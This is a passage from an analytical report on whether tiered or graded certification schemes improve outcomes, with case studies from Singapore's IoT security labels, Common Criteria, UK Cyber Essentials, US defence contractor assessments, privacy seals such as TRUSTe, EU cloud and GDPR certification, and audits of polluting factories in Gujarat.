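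Tying the target to the best product could discourage companies from making it, for the same reason that they might hide good designs from the EPA. But a clear leader could benefit from such a target. If one company's refrigerators already use 300 kWh and its rivals' use 400, a target of 300 would force only the rivals to redesign their products. Companies have the most reason to avoid making a better product if they could build one exceptional model but would struggle to bring the rest of their range up to it.

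## Do graded cybersecurity schemes lead to better security?

Graded cybersecurity schemes get some firms to fix basic weaknesses, but there is little good evidence that a higher grade means fewer successful attacks. When Singapore offered device makers four levels, more than four in five applications were for the lowest. Some makers now aim higher, possibly because a legal minimum is coming. Britain has figures on attacks against certified organisations, but the best-known figure compares organisations that chose certification with ones that didn't, so the difference may not be due to certification.

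Security is also harder to measure than electricity use. A laboratory can meter a refrigerator, but a router that nobody has broken into may have avoided a break-in through good design or luck. Schemes therefore grade things that an assessor can check in advance. Some grade the protections in place, and others grade assurance, which is the strength of the evidence that those protections exist and work. A higher assurance level means that someone has checked the claims more thoroughly, but not necessarily that the product is safer.

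### Singapore's four levels

Singapore launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in October 2020. It covers internet-connected consumer devices, such as routers, cameras, door locks and lights, and the label shows a device's level as one to four asterisks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT Publication No. 2 Scheme Specifications* (2025) sets out the levels, which a device must meet in order.

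| Level | What it adds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No universal default password, a way to report security flaws, and software updates | The maker declares; a laboratory and the agency review the documents |
| 2 | All mandatory requirements of a European standard for consumer devices | As for Level 1 |
| 3 | Eight requirements for secure development | As for Level 1, and the laboratory also scans the software |
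| 4 | Resistance to common attacks | The laboratory also tries to break in |

A universal default password is the same on every unit of a model, so an attacker who learns it can try it on all of them.

For Levels 1 and 2, the maker declares that its device meets the requirements and must send evidence, such as screenshots and process charts, to an approved laboratory. The laboratory judges whether the documents meet each requirement and the agency then reviews them, but neither has to test the device.

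At Level 3 the laboratory uses automated tools to check the device's software and its phone app for common coding errors, known flaws in third-party components, and malware. If a device passes, the agency expects it to withstand amateurs using ready-made attack tools. At Level 4 testers attack the device without inside knowledge of its design. Tan (2023), an agency official, warns in the presentation *Cybersecurity Certification/Labelling Schemes* that even a Level 4 device isn't impervious to attack.

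The scale's levels reflect both the protections a product has and how rigorously it was tested. Level 2 requires more protections than Level 1, while Level 4 differs from Level 3 mainly in requiring a harder test. Two identical cameras could carry different labels only because one maker paid for testing.

Testing can still make a device safer. When the scan finds a real flaw, the maker has to fix it, and the laboratory scans the software again. If there are many known flaws, the agency urges the maker to withdraw the application and repair the product first. Shoppers see only the products that got a label, much as buyers never see the rejections in Farhi and colleagues' model, but a device that failed may be safer when the maker resubmits it.

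### Most makers chose Level 1

*Security in the Billions* (Mitchell, Rowley and colleagues, 2022) counted 176 labels on the agency's list in July 2022, including 148 at Level 1, 16 at Level 2 and 10 at Level 4. It reported that nobody was choosing Level 3. By May 2023 the scheme had labelled nearly 300 devices. Tan gave the split as 82% at Level 1, 8% at Level 2, 2% at Level 3 and 8% at Level 4.

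These figures include routers, which must have at least a Level 1 label to be sold in Singapore. Of every 100 labelled devices in Tan's figures, 49 were routers and 82 were at Level 1. If all 49 routers were at Level 1, then so were 33 of the 51 devices whose makers could have stayed out of the scheme, or 65%. The true share must be higher, because a few Asus routers had reached the upper levels.

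So at least about two-thirds of the makers' voluntary labels were the cheapest on offer. Agency officials said in both 2022 and 2023 that makers were applying for higher levels after getting Level 1. Some may have done so, but Level 1's share of applications only fell from 84% in October 2022 to 82% seven months later, so new applicants at Level 1 must have nearly offset any makers moving up.

Buyers may not give makers much reason to seek a higher level. In a survey that Tan cites, 82% of Singapore consumers said they would consider a cybersecurity label, among other things, when buying a smart device. This doesn't show that they would pay more for two asterisks than for one, which a maker needs to know before seeking Level 2.

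Level 3 seems to offer too little value of its own. To get it, a maker has to meet the development requirements, hand over its software and pay a laboratory. After that, the attack test may seem a small extra step to reach the top label, which would explain why Level 4 was four times as common. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agency could simplify the scheme if nobody wants one of its levels.

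### Did Level 1 change anything?

A label with low requirements can still lead to improvements if firms were doing even less before. *Transforming Mindsets, Harmonising Standards* (Lim, 2022) gives the best evidence that this happened in Singapore. Companies new to the scheme took an average of 60 days to complete a Level 1 application, compared with 2 days for experienced applicants. Lim, who headed the agency's engineering centre, explains that newcomers needed time to make engineering changes and set up a support policy.

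The agency runs the scheme, so it isn't a neutral source, and companies must have spent some of those 60 days on paperwork. But I doubt a company would need two months if its products already met three simple requirements and it had the documents ready, so I would expect symbolic adoption to be quicker.

Once a company has changed how it sets passwords and handles updates, it can label its next model with little extra work, so counting labels overstates how many companies changed their practices. In March 2025, the ten newest products listed in the agency's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* were all from TP-Link.

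Some makers had probably already done the work that Level 1 requires. Britain accepts any Singapore label as proof of compliance with its product security law for connected consumer devices, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*. In return, a device that complies with the British law can get a Level 1 label through a simplified application. A company that sells the same camera in Britain and Singapore may therefore get Level 1 without making the camera any more secure than British law requires.

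Comparisons over time need some care because the agency redesigned the levels in October 2022. Level 2 used to centre on secure development practices, but those moved to Level 3, and Level 2 now requires compliance with the European standard.

### A higher minimum for routers

When an attacker takes over a router, the people harmed are often not its owners but strangers. In 2016 attackers used the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked home routers, cameras and other devices, to make much of the internet unreachable on the US East Coast. Buyers have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits others, so a voluntary label is a weak remedy here. The harm also depends more on the least secure devices than on the average one.

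Singapore now plans to make Level 2 compulsory for home routers. In *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information expects the new rules to come into force by the end of 2027. It describes Level 1 as insufficient against attacks that exploit weak encryption, authentication or data storage.

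Makers seem to be preparing for a higher minimum. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS Full Product List* had 897 active and archived entries in early December 2026. Of the ten newest, issued between October 30 and November 19, two are at Level 4, six at Level 2 and two at Level 1. Nine of the ten are routers or home Wi-Fi systems, and eight of those nine exceed the current minimum of Level 1. In March 2025, the ten newest entries were all at Level 1.

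Ten entries are a tiny sample, and five of the recent ones are Asus models that got their labels on the same day. The two sets also contain different kinds of products, since eight of the ten older devices were cameras. Even if the shift is real, it would be a mistake to credit the voluntary tiers. A company designing a router in 2026 knows that Level 1 will soon be too low for Singapore, so it may be choosing Level 2 just to comply early.

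Cameras are a useful comparison because their makers can still choose whether to take part, although the government was considering compulsory labels for them in January 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI's Response to PQ on Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements of Consumer IP Cameras*. If routers move to Level 2 over the next year while cameras stay at Level 1, the coming law is the more likely cause. If both move, customer demand or cheaper engineering may be contributing.

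The voluntary levels may also have helped by giving the government a tested standard to make compulsory. Mitchell and colleagues recommended in 2022 that Singapore gradually require the second level, and by 2026 makers, laboratories and officials had years of practice with it. Economists' models of tier choice leave out this benefit. A possible drawback, as with ENERGY STAR, is that companies may be slower to show they can reach the upper level if they expect it to become the minimum.

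### Labels that other countries accept

Foreign recognition gives makers that want to sell in Germany or South Korea a reason to go past Level 1 of Singapore's scheme, even if shoppers in Singapore ignore the asterisks on the label. Germany has a single-level label and accepts devices that reach Singapore's Level 2. South Korea has three levels, Lite, Basic and Standard, and treats its Basic as equal to Singapore's Level 3.

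Finland also used to accept Level 3, but it closed its own labelling scheme, and the arrangement ended on August 1, 2025. The current arrangements give Level 4 devices no more than Level 3 devices get, so a maker would seek the fourth asterisk only if it valued the higher rating itself.

A level's name is also a poor guide to what it requires. Korea requires laboratory tests at all three of its levels, including Lite, while Singapore requires them only at the top two. Japan and Singapore began recognising each other's entry-level labels in June 2026, but a device with a Singapore label still needs extra evidence on nine of Japan's requirements.

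The United States chose a scheme with a single level. In March 2024, the Federal Communications Commission approved rules for the voluntary US Cyber Trust Mark, which a product must pass tests at an accredited laboratory to earn. The scheme avoids a cheap, self-declared bottom level, but it gives makers no official reward for exceeding the standard.

### A thorough check of a modest claim

Business and government buyers often rely on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A document called a security target first states what the product protects and against whom. A laboratory then evaluates the product at one of seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Higher levels require more evidence from the developer and closer examination by the laboratory. At EAL1 the laboratory mainly tests whether the product works as documented. At EAL4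 it also studies the design and some of the source code, and at EAL7 the developer must verify the design mathematically.

A product can therefore earn a high level by meeting modest security requirements. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned an EAL4 certificate in 2002, but its requirements were written for settings where users were not hostile and attempts to break in would be casual or accidental. Although the laboratory checked carefully that Windows met those requirements, the certificate gave buyers little information about how it would fare against determined attackers on the internet. A product with an EAL2 certificate and a more demanding security target could well have been safer.

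Some certificates add a separate grade for resistance to attack. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Common Criteria Scheme Archived Certified Product List* includes a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, with the grade "EAL4+AVA_VAN.5". The plus sign means the evaluation went beyond EAL4 in some respect. "AVA_VAN.5" refers to the most demanding kind of vulnerability analysis, in which testers assume a highly capable attacker. A buyer who looks only at the 4 would miss the grade for resistance to attack, which is the most useful part.

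In about 2010, the US government stopped treating higher levels as a goal. Evaluations at those levels were slow and expensive, and a developer could have a new version on sale before the old one was certified. Results were also hard to compare because developers could largely define their own security targets. American officials began to require each type of product, such as firewalls or mobile devices, to meet a detailed set of criteria, with tests that different laboratories could repeat.

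In 2014 the countries that recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates made a similar change. They had accepted evaluations up to EAL4, but lowered the limit to EAL2 unless a product met requirements the countries had written together. European buyers still ask for high levels for some products, notably smart cards, where attackers may have the chip and plenty of time to work on it.

The change was a policy judgement, not based on a study that counted breaches, but the argument for it is convincing. Ranked grades encourage buyers to ask for a higher grade, which developers can get without making the product more secure.

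### One set of controls, two depths of checking

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, certifies organisations instead of products. It requires five kinds of technical control: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on user access, and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews its answers. According to DSIT, the government department responsible, Cyber Essentials Plus has the same requirements but adds independent tests on a sample of the organisation's systems. The certificate lasts a year.

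Plus is therefore a higher assurance level in the strict sense. If two organisations have the same controls, the one with Plus should be no safer, but its certificate should be easier to believe. In practice, the tests may also uncover unpatched laptops or forgotten accounts that a self-assessment missed, and fixing these would make the organisation safer.

Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had either certificate at the end of February 2024 (just over 31,000 of more than 5 million), according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. The basic certificate is more common, and organisations need it before they can get Plus.

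According to the same article, cyberattacks in Britain were at record highs while ministers were celebrating the scheme's success. This is a fair criticism of how few organisations the scheme reaches, but it doesn't show that certification is ineffective. The scheme covers under 1% of organisations, so it could hardly change the national total even if it stopped every attack on them.

### The 92% figure

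In 2024 a British minister said that the government could now prove that Cyber Essentials works. The speech, which the government published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, cites insurance data in which certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim. *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the same figure for organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place". The two groups may differ, because an organisation can have the controls without the certificate.

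The 92% gap is large, and claims at least record real losses, but comparing the two groups doesn't show what certification changed in either. Suppose 5% of uncertified organisations and 0.4% of certified ones make a claim in a year, a difference of 92%. If the certified organisations would otherwise have had a claim rate of 2%, certification prevented four in five of their claims, but it prevented only one in five if they were already careful and would have had a rate of 0.5%.

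Selection on this scale is plausible. An organisation that pays for a voluntary security certificate probably also backs up its files and trains its staff, neither of which is among the five controls. Smaller British organisations can also get a modest cyber-insurance policy with their certificate. Uncertified ones have to buy cover themselves, and those that expect a cyber incident are more likely to do so. If the comparison includes both groups, some of the gap comes from differences in who has insurance.

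Selection probably doesn't explain everything, since the controls address well-known methods of attack. Researchers at Lancaster University examined 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet and found that the five controls would fully or partly protect against nearly all of them. This finding applies to controls that have been set up properly, and it doesn't show how often certified organisations keep them that way.

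The wealth manager St James's Place requires Cyber Essentials Plus throughout its network of partner firms and reports around 80% fewer security incidents, according to the *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* from IASME, which runs the scheme. Because certification was mandatory, it wasn't limited to partners who were already careful, which avoids part of the selection problem. But there was no comparison group, and the company may have tightened other security measures at the same time. It may also have introduced the requirement after an unusually bad year, in which case incidents would have fallen anyway.

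Most of the other official evidence consists of opinions. The NCSC reports that 88% of respondents believe the scheme has improved their understanding of cyber risks, and 69% of those with the certificate believe it has made them more competitive. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation* also measures how confident organisations are in the effect of the controls. These answers help explain why organisations renew, but an organisation can be confident in a control that has never been tested by a serious attack.

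A government-funded programme that helped 311 small organisations get Plus for free might have allowed a better study. If it had chosen them by lottery from a larger group of applicants, researchers could have compared incidents among those it chose and those it didn't, and selection would not have explained any difference.

### What contractors told the Pentagon

American defence contractors provide the clearest evidence that self-declaration can fail. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements published by NIST. For several years the defence department mostly relied on contractors' own statements that they complied. Its inspector general examined a small group of contractors in 2019 and found that they didn't consistently meet the requirements. Some failed to use strong passwords or multifactor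 authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

From late 2020 contractors had to report a score. A contractor that meets every requirement gets 110, and each unmet requirement subtracts 1, 3 or 5 points, so the lowest possible score is −203. In January 2021 a contractor called MORSECORP reported 104. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its actual score was −142, but it didn't correct its report until June 2023, after receiving a government subpoena. In 2025 MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle a case that a whistleblower had started under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government that lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf.

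Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, also settled, paying $9 million in 2022 in a case that a former employee had started. Georgia Tech's research corporation settled for $875,000 in 2025. The government had alleged, among other things, that a reported score of 98 didn't apply to any system the university used for the contracts.

These cases show that some self-reported scores were badly wrong, but not how many. The inspector general's sample was small, and lawsuits tend to arise where a witness or document exists. A difference of 246 points is unlikely to be typical.

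The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Some contracts require contractors to hold a particular CMMC level, so the scheme is included here as a comparison with voluntary certification.

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | An outside assessor every three years, or the contractor for some contracts |
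| 3 | The most sensitive of this information | 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

The original 2020 plan had five levels, all requiring outside assessment. In 2021, after complaints about the cost to small firms, the department dropped two levels that had served mainly as steps between the others. It also went back to self-assessment at Level 1. Requirements began to appear in new contracts in November 2025, mostly with self-assessment at first. The department plans to make outside assessment at Level 2 a general condition for the relevant contracts from November 10, 2026, with Level 3 following a year later.

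The department estimated in 2024 that about 221,000 companies would eventually need to meet one of the scheme's levels. About 139,000 would need only Level 1, while about 77,000 would need an outside assessment at Level 2. Most companies would therefore still assess themselves, but nearly all of those with sensitive information would need an outside assessor.

CMMC bases the level a contractor needs on the harm that a breach could cause. This avoids the main weakness of Singapore's scheme, in which a maker can choose the cheapest level whatever its product does. A contractor can get a conditional Level 2 certificate with 88 of the 110 points, but it has to fix the remaining problems within 180 days, and it can't postpone most of the weightier ones. But a company that needs only Level 1 has little reason to do more, unless it hopes to win more sensitive work.

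### Matching grades to breaches

To learn whether a higher grade prevents attacks, researchers need to match records of attacks to grades. Singapore has some of the data they would need. An official told Cybersecurity Magazine that the agency tracks the number of labelled products, movement towards higher levels, public awareness of the label, and the number of infected devices. An international operation against a botnet found about 2,700 infected devices in Singapore, and the official hopes for fewer as labelled products spread.

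A fall in the total number of infected routers wouldn't show that the labels worked, since police operations and the replacement of old routers would also reduce it. Infection rates by level would be much more useful. Suppose homes in Singapore had 100,000 Level 1 routers, 300 of them infected, and 20,000 Level 2 routers, 40 of them infected. The rates would be 0.3% and 0.2%, a much smaller gap than the raw counts suggest. The coming rule requiring Level 2 would allow a stronger test, because it will apply to makers that would never have chosen that level. Researchers could compare those makers' routers from before and after the change.

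The US defence department could do something similar for contractors, which must report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. But a company that meets all 110 requirements monitors its systems, so it will discover intrusions that a careless company misses. An effective certificate could therefore appear to increase the number of incidents, and researchers would have to allow for this. Insurance claims should be less distorted, because a company can hardly overlook ransomware that has locked its files. Insurers that have covered the same organisations before and after certification probably hold the best evidence.

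## Do privacy seals identify companies that protect data better?

In about 2006, popular websites with TRUSTe, the best-known American privacy seal, were roughly twice as likely as other popular sites to fail tests for spam, spyware and similar problems. Sites with a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau probably did better, but there were few of them. Both seals had a single level, so they serve here as comparisons. Researchers have hardly evaluated tiered privacy schemes.

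### The TRUSTe seal and half a million websites

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared the member lists of two seal programmes with safety ratings for more than 500,000 popular websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited each site, entered a different email address in every web form and counted the messages that arrived. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

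| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Certified sites might fail more often because they are busy and commercial. When Edelman controlled for each site's traffic and whether its address ended in .com or .org, the link between the TRUSTe seal and bad ratings weakened by only about a fifth. Edelman then looked only at sites with downloads or email forms, since a site with neither has fewer ways to fail. Among these sites, the link was still statistically significant but about half as strong as in the raw data. If an uncertified site had a 5% chance of a bad rating, a link of that strength would give a similar certified site a chance of about 7%. The raw figures therefore probably exaggerate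 the gap between similar sites.

The gap also shrinks when TRUSTe's less popular members are included. Of the 1,554 sites on its full list in January 2006, 3.4% had bad ratings.

### How a seal attracts the wrong sites

A seal should make visitors trust a site more only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so seeing the seal was a reason to trust a site slightly less.

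Adverse selection of this kind can develop gradually. A group of reputable companies founded TRUSTe, partly because they preferred private certification to government regulation. Visitors saw the seal on the sites of Microsoft and eBay and learned to trust it. That made the seal valuable to sites with no reputation, and probably most valuable to those that made their money by collecting email addresses. These sites could get the seal easily, because TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how much email a member sent or what its software did, and TRUSTe relied mainly on members' own statements about their practices. The seal therefore failed Spence's condition for a useful signal, which is that good applicants can earn it more easily than bad ones.

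Visitors should eventually learn to ignore such a seal, and then no site would pay for it. Edelman suggests that the seal can survive because some people learn slowly or not at all. If so, its membership should get worse while its good reputation lasts. The share of members with bad ratings rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006.

That trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because Edelman had no ratings from earlier years and assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. A site that was honest in 1999 and sent spam in 2006 counts as bad in both years. Finding no bad sites among 28 also means very little when the general rate is only 2.5%.

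### A stricter seal with few takers

The BBBOnline privacy seal was run by the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a network of American organisations that handle complaints about businesses. It cost up to $7,000 a year, close to TRUSTe's maximum of $7,999, but was harder to get. Applicants had to belong to their local BBB, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, meet about three dozen rules on their privacy policy and practices, and undergo a detailed evaluation by BBB. An established firm with few complaints had already done much of the work needed to qualify, but a site that relied on spam would have struggled to fake compliance.

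The results fit that explanation, but the numbers are small. Three of the 287 BBBOnline sites had bad ratings, compared with about 7 expected at the general rate, and Edelman's regressions can't rule out chance. For sites with forms or downloads, the paper's table shows a negative link between the seal and trustworthiness, although Edelman describes it as positive in the text. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because with only three bad sites, a negative link of that size would mean that only about 30 of the 287 had a form or a download.

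BBB's care also kept the scheme small. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. Its separate Reliability seal had about 50,000 members but involved less scrutiny, and those members were somewhat less trustworthy than privacy seal holders.

BBBOnline therefore seems to have avoided adverse selection, though perhaps only by admitting firms that were already careful.

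### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) called its certification process rigorous. It said that, on average, 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first.

The 12% rejection rate is evidence of useful screening only if the applicants TRUSTe rejected were the bad ones. If it rejected applicants at random, the share of bad sites among the rest stayed the same. If all the rejected applicants were bad, then out of 100 applicants, TRUSTe would have rejected 12 bad sites and certified about 5 more among the remaining 88. About 17% of applicants would have been bad, nearly seven times the general rate. TRUSTe would then have been a better filter than it seemed, but its seal would also have attracted bad sites even more strongly than Edelman's figures suggest.

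The claim about changes is harder to judge, because rewording a privacy policy would count as a change. But it does point to a gap in Edelman's evidence, since TRUSTe could have improved its members and still had members who were worse than average as a group, if they were bad enough to begin with.

TRUSTe's handling of complaints is weak evidence that it improved its members much. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe answered that complaints had led to severe sanctions, citing Gratis Internet, whose certification it ended before New York's attorney general sued the company. But according to Edelman, TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 and found nothing wrong. The lawsuit later revealed that Gratis had sold the details of 7.2 million users.

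TRUSTe also said that one of the four sites Edelman criticised by name, FunWebProducts, had never been certified and was on the member list by mistake. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the list had also included six near-identical sites, some for at least 17 months. Even if all seven were among the 50 bad sites, removing them would leave 43 bad sites out of 917, or 4.7%, still nearly twice the rate for other sites.

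### Safety ratings and data handling

TRUSTe's stronger objection was that SiteAdvisor is not an authority on privacy. A site that sends members hundreds of emails a week, and says so in its privacy policy, could keep its TRUSTe seal but fail SiteAdvisor's test. A shop that secretly sold its customers' purchase histories would probably pass the test.

Edelman argues that visitors treat the seal as a general sign of good conduct, so SiteAdvisor measures what they care about. That seems right for spam and spyware, but SiteAdvisor's ratings don't show how certified companies handle data. LaRose and Rifon came closer to measuring this in a smaller study that Edelman cites. They scored 200 sites by hand and found that the privacy policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites.

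For *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (2018), researchers ran free Android apps for children and recorded what each one sent over the internet. They compared 237 apps certified under the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) with the full set of 5,855. Of the certified apps, 24 (10.1%) sent location or contact details without consent, about double the rate in the full set. On most other measures, the certified apps were about the same as the rest.

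The results varied a lot by certifier. Ten of the 24 apps certified by TRUSTe sent such details, compared with 1 of the 66 certified by the Children's Advertising Review Unit. Without the TRUSTe-certified apps, the rate for certified apps falls to 6.6%, much closer to the 4.8% for the full set. But the TRUSTe-certified apps came from only seven companies, so one or two careless developers could account for most of their high rate.

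Most certifiers published no list of certified apps, so the researchers had to search the web for them. The researchers also warn that legal exemptions may cover some of the transmissions. Certification under COPPA brings more lenient enforcement, which gives companies with the most to fear from regulators an extra reason to apply.

### A thousand missed reviews

In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against TRUSTe, alleging that it had promised to recertify every company each year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. It settled without admitting wrongdoing, the journalist Bailey reported.

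TRUSTe said that the missed reviews were less than 10% of those due and involved clients with multi-year agreements. If that figure is right, most certified companies got their yearly review, but visitors couldn't tell from a seal whether the company had been reviewed recently.

The payment came to less than $200 per missed review. Advocacy groups called it too low to deter future violations, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The FTC answered that the payment reflected a significant portion of what clients had paid TRUSTe for those reviews. If so, TRUSTe may have kept some of the money for reviews it never did.

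The case doesn't show that the companies whose yearly reviews TRUSTe skipped misused anyone's data. TRUSTe's records could help show whether they did. If those companies later had more complaints or violations than similar companies TRUSTe had reviewed, the difference would be a rough measure of how much a yearly review helps.

### Do people trust privacy seals?

Companies seem to think that seals attract customers. Hundreds renewed their TRUSTe certificates year after year, and Edelman notes that a company can easily test a seal by showing it to some visitors and not others. Edelman also cites research by Baye and Morgan, which found that merchants with seals on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers.

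People can also react badly to a seal. In an online experiment with 757 participants, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024, *Why so skeptical?*) found that people became sceptical when a seal seemed unreliable or the organisation behind it lacked credibility. Sceptical participants mistrusted the website's provider more, felt less protected and suspected the provider of trying to manipulate them. A company that handles data well could therefore lose trust by displaying a seal that people doubt.

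Lins and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated how effective seals are, because they often used well-known seals and presented them favourably. Their own experiment measured what people thought of a provider, not what they bought. It also provides little evidence about how many people notice a seal, since study participants probably look at a page more carefully than someone shopping in a hurry.

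### A cloud code with nobody at Level 1

The EU Cloud Code of Conduct is a voluntary scheme with three levels that cloud providers use to show they comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. According to EU Cloud CoC's *Levels of Compliance*, a service must follow every rule in the code at every level, and only the evidence differs. The levels are therefore assurance levels, like the two Cyber Essentials certificates for organisations. The provider chooses which level to seek, and a monitoring body decides whether it qualifies.

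EU Cloud CoC's *List of adherent services* had 36 entries in late November 2026.

| Level | Evidence that the service follows the code | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider's own review and documents, which the monitoring body checks | 0 |
| 2 | The same, plus outside audits or certificates for some of the rules | 33 |
| 3 | Outside audits or certificates for all of the rules | 3 |

No company has chosen the lowest level in this cloud scheme, whereas more than four in five labels in Singapore's scheme for smart devices were at the lowest level. The difference is probably because cloud providers already have much of the evidence they need for Level 2. For example, Microsoft's *EU Cloud Code of Conduct* explains that the company relied on three international certificates for security and privacy management that its Azure service already held. Once a provider has paid for such audits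 to satisfy its business customers, Level 2 costs little more than Level 1. Only Cisco and Fabasoft have reached Level 3, which requires outside evidence for the remaining rules too.

So the providers at Level 2 may still be choosing the cheapest label that is useful to them. The level also doesn't show how many of the code's rules outsiders have audited. The monitoring body requires audits for only an "adequate share" of the rules and decides what is adequate. One Level 2 service might have audits for a third of the rules and another for nearly all of them.

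The number of entries is also a poor measure of uptake. The 36 entries belong to 23 companies, and SAP alone has ten. But a single entry can cover many products, and EU Cloud CoC advertises more than 1,250 services.

The register does make missed reviews easier to spot than they were at TRUSTe, because it lists when each service was last assessed and when its next assessment is due. In late November, two entries were overdue, one by ten days and the other by about three months. The register marked the later one as being renewed.

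### Official certificates under EU law

The GDPR also provides for official certificates, but few schemes exist eight years after the law took effect. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, had 17 entries in its register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, in August 2026, one of them an extension of another scheme. The French regulator, CNIL, listed 13 schemes in *GDPR and Data Protection Act certifications* (2026) in January, including one that was still to come. Both lists count schemes rather than the companies that hold certificates. Businesses have reported that certification isn't widely used because schemes are slow and complicated to develop.

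The law is stricter than TRUSTe was in practice. *Article 42 Certification* limits a certificate to three years and requires the certifier or regulator to withdraw it if the holder stops meeting the requirements.

But a certificate can cover very little of what a company does. Europrivacy, which runs one of the schemes, explains that only data-processing activities can be certified under Article 42, not whole companies. It recommends starting with priority activities and adding others gradually. A company could instead certify its payroll system and leave out the advertising business that worries its users, in which case selection would happen within the company.

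Some certificates also leave out things customers might expect. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, says in *The certification scheme "GDPR CARPA"* that its certificate does not certify the security of data processing. Certification assesses whether the company has a system for choosing and implementing security measures.

Demand for privacy seals may grow for legal reasons. In April 2026 the EDPB issued an opinion on approving Europrivacy's seal as a tool for transferring personal data out of the EU, according to EDPB's *Certification*. A company outside the EU could then want the seal to receive European data, even if its customers never notice it.

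It is still unknown whether any of these certificates improves data protection, and the tiered cloud code would be especially hard to evaluate from breaches alone. If 5% of services had a serious breach each year, the 33 entries at Level 2 would average fewer than two breaches a year in total, and the three at Level 3 would average about one every seven years. Researchers would learn more by comparing what services do with data before and after certification, using the measurement methods from the study of children's apps.

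## How much depends on who checks and what failure costs?

Checks can fail. TRUSTe missed reviews, some defence contractors reported inflated scores, and fake products earned ENERGY STAR labels. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much better firms behave when checks work. Honest audits reduced pollution, but mostly at factories that faced heavy penalties. Voluntary programmes without penalties have a poor record, and adding outside auditors to one of them made no measurable difference.

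Most of the evidence in these studies is about checking and penalties rather than tiers. Only LEED, included as a comparison, has ranked levels, and the Gujarat audits were compulsory.

### Auditors that factories can't choose

Gujarat's High Court set up a system in 1996 that requires highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000. So some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

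Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
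- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat ones.

The other factories kept the old system, and near the end of the second year the researchers had some of these factories' readings repeated too. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings.

The auditors' figures also bunched just below the limit. The table gives the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

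| Factories | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Unlike the bunching in LEED scores, this pattern has a clear cause. The researchers' second set of readings showed that auditors were making up plausible figures, and that factories were not cutting their emissions to just under the limit.

Across all the pollutants, about 44% of readings under the old system were really over the limit, and auditors reported roughly two-thirds of those as compliant. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding better auditors.

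### Cleaner factories, but mainly the dirtiest ones

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a cut of about 43 milligrams per litre. Factories that released water without further treatment averaged 191, and the legal limit was 30, so such a cut would have made the average factory noticeably cleaner but left it far over the limit.

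A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduced the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

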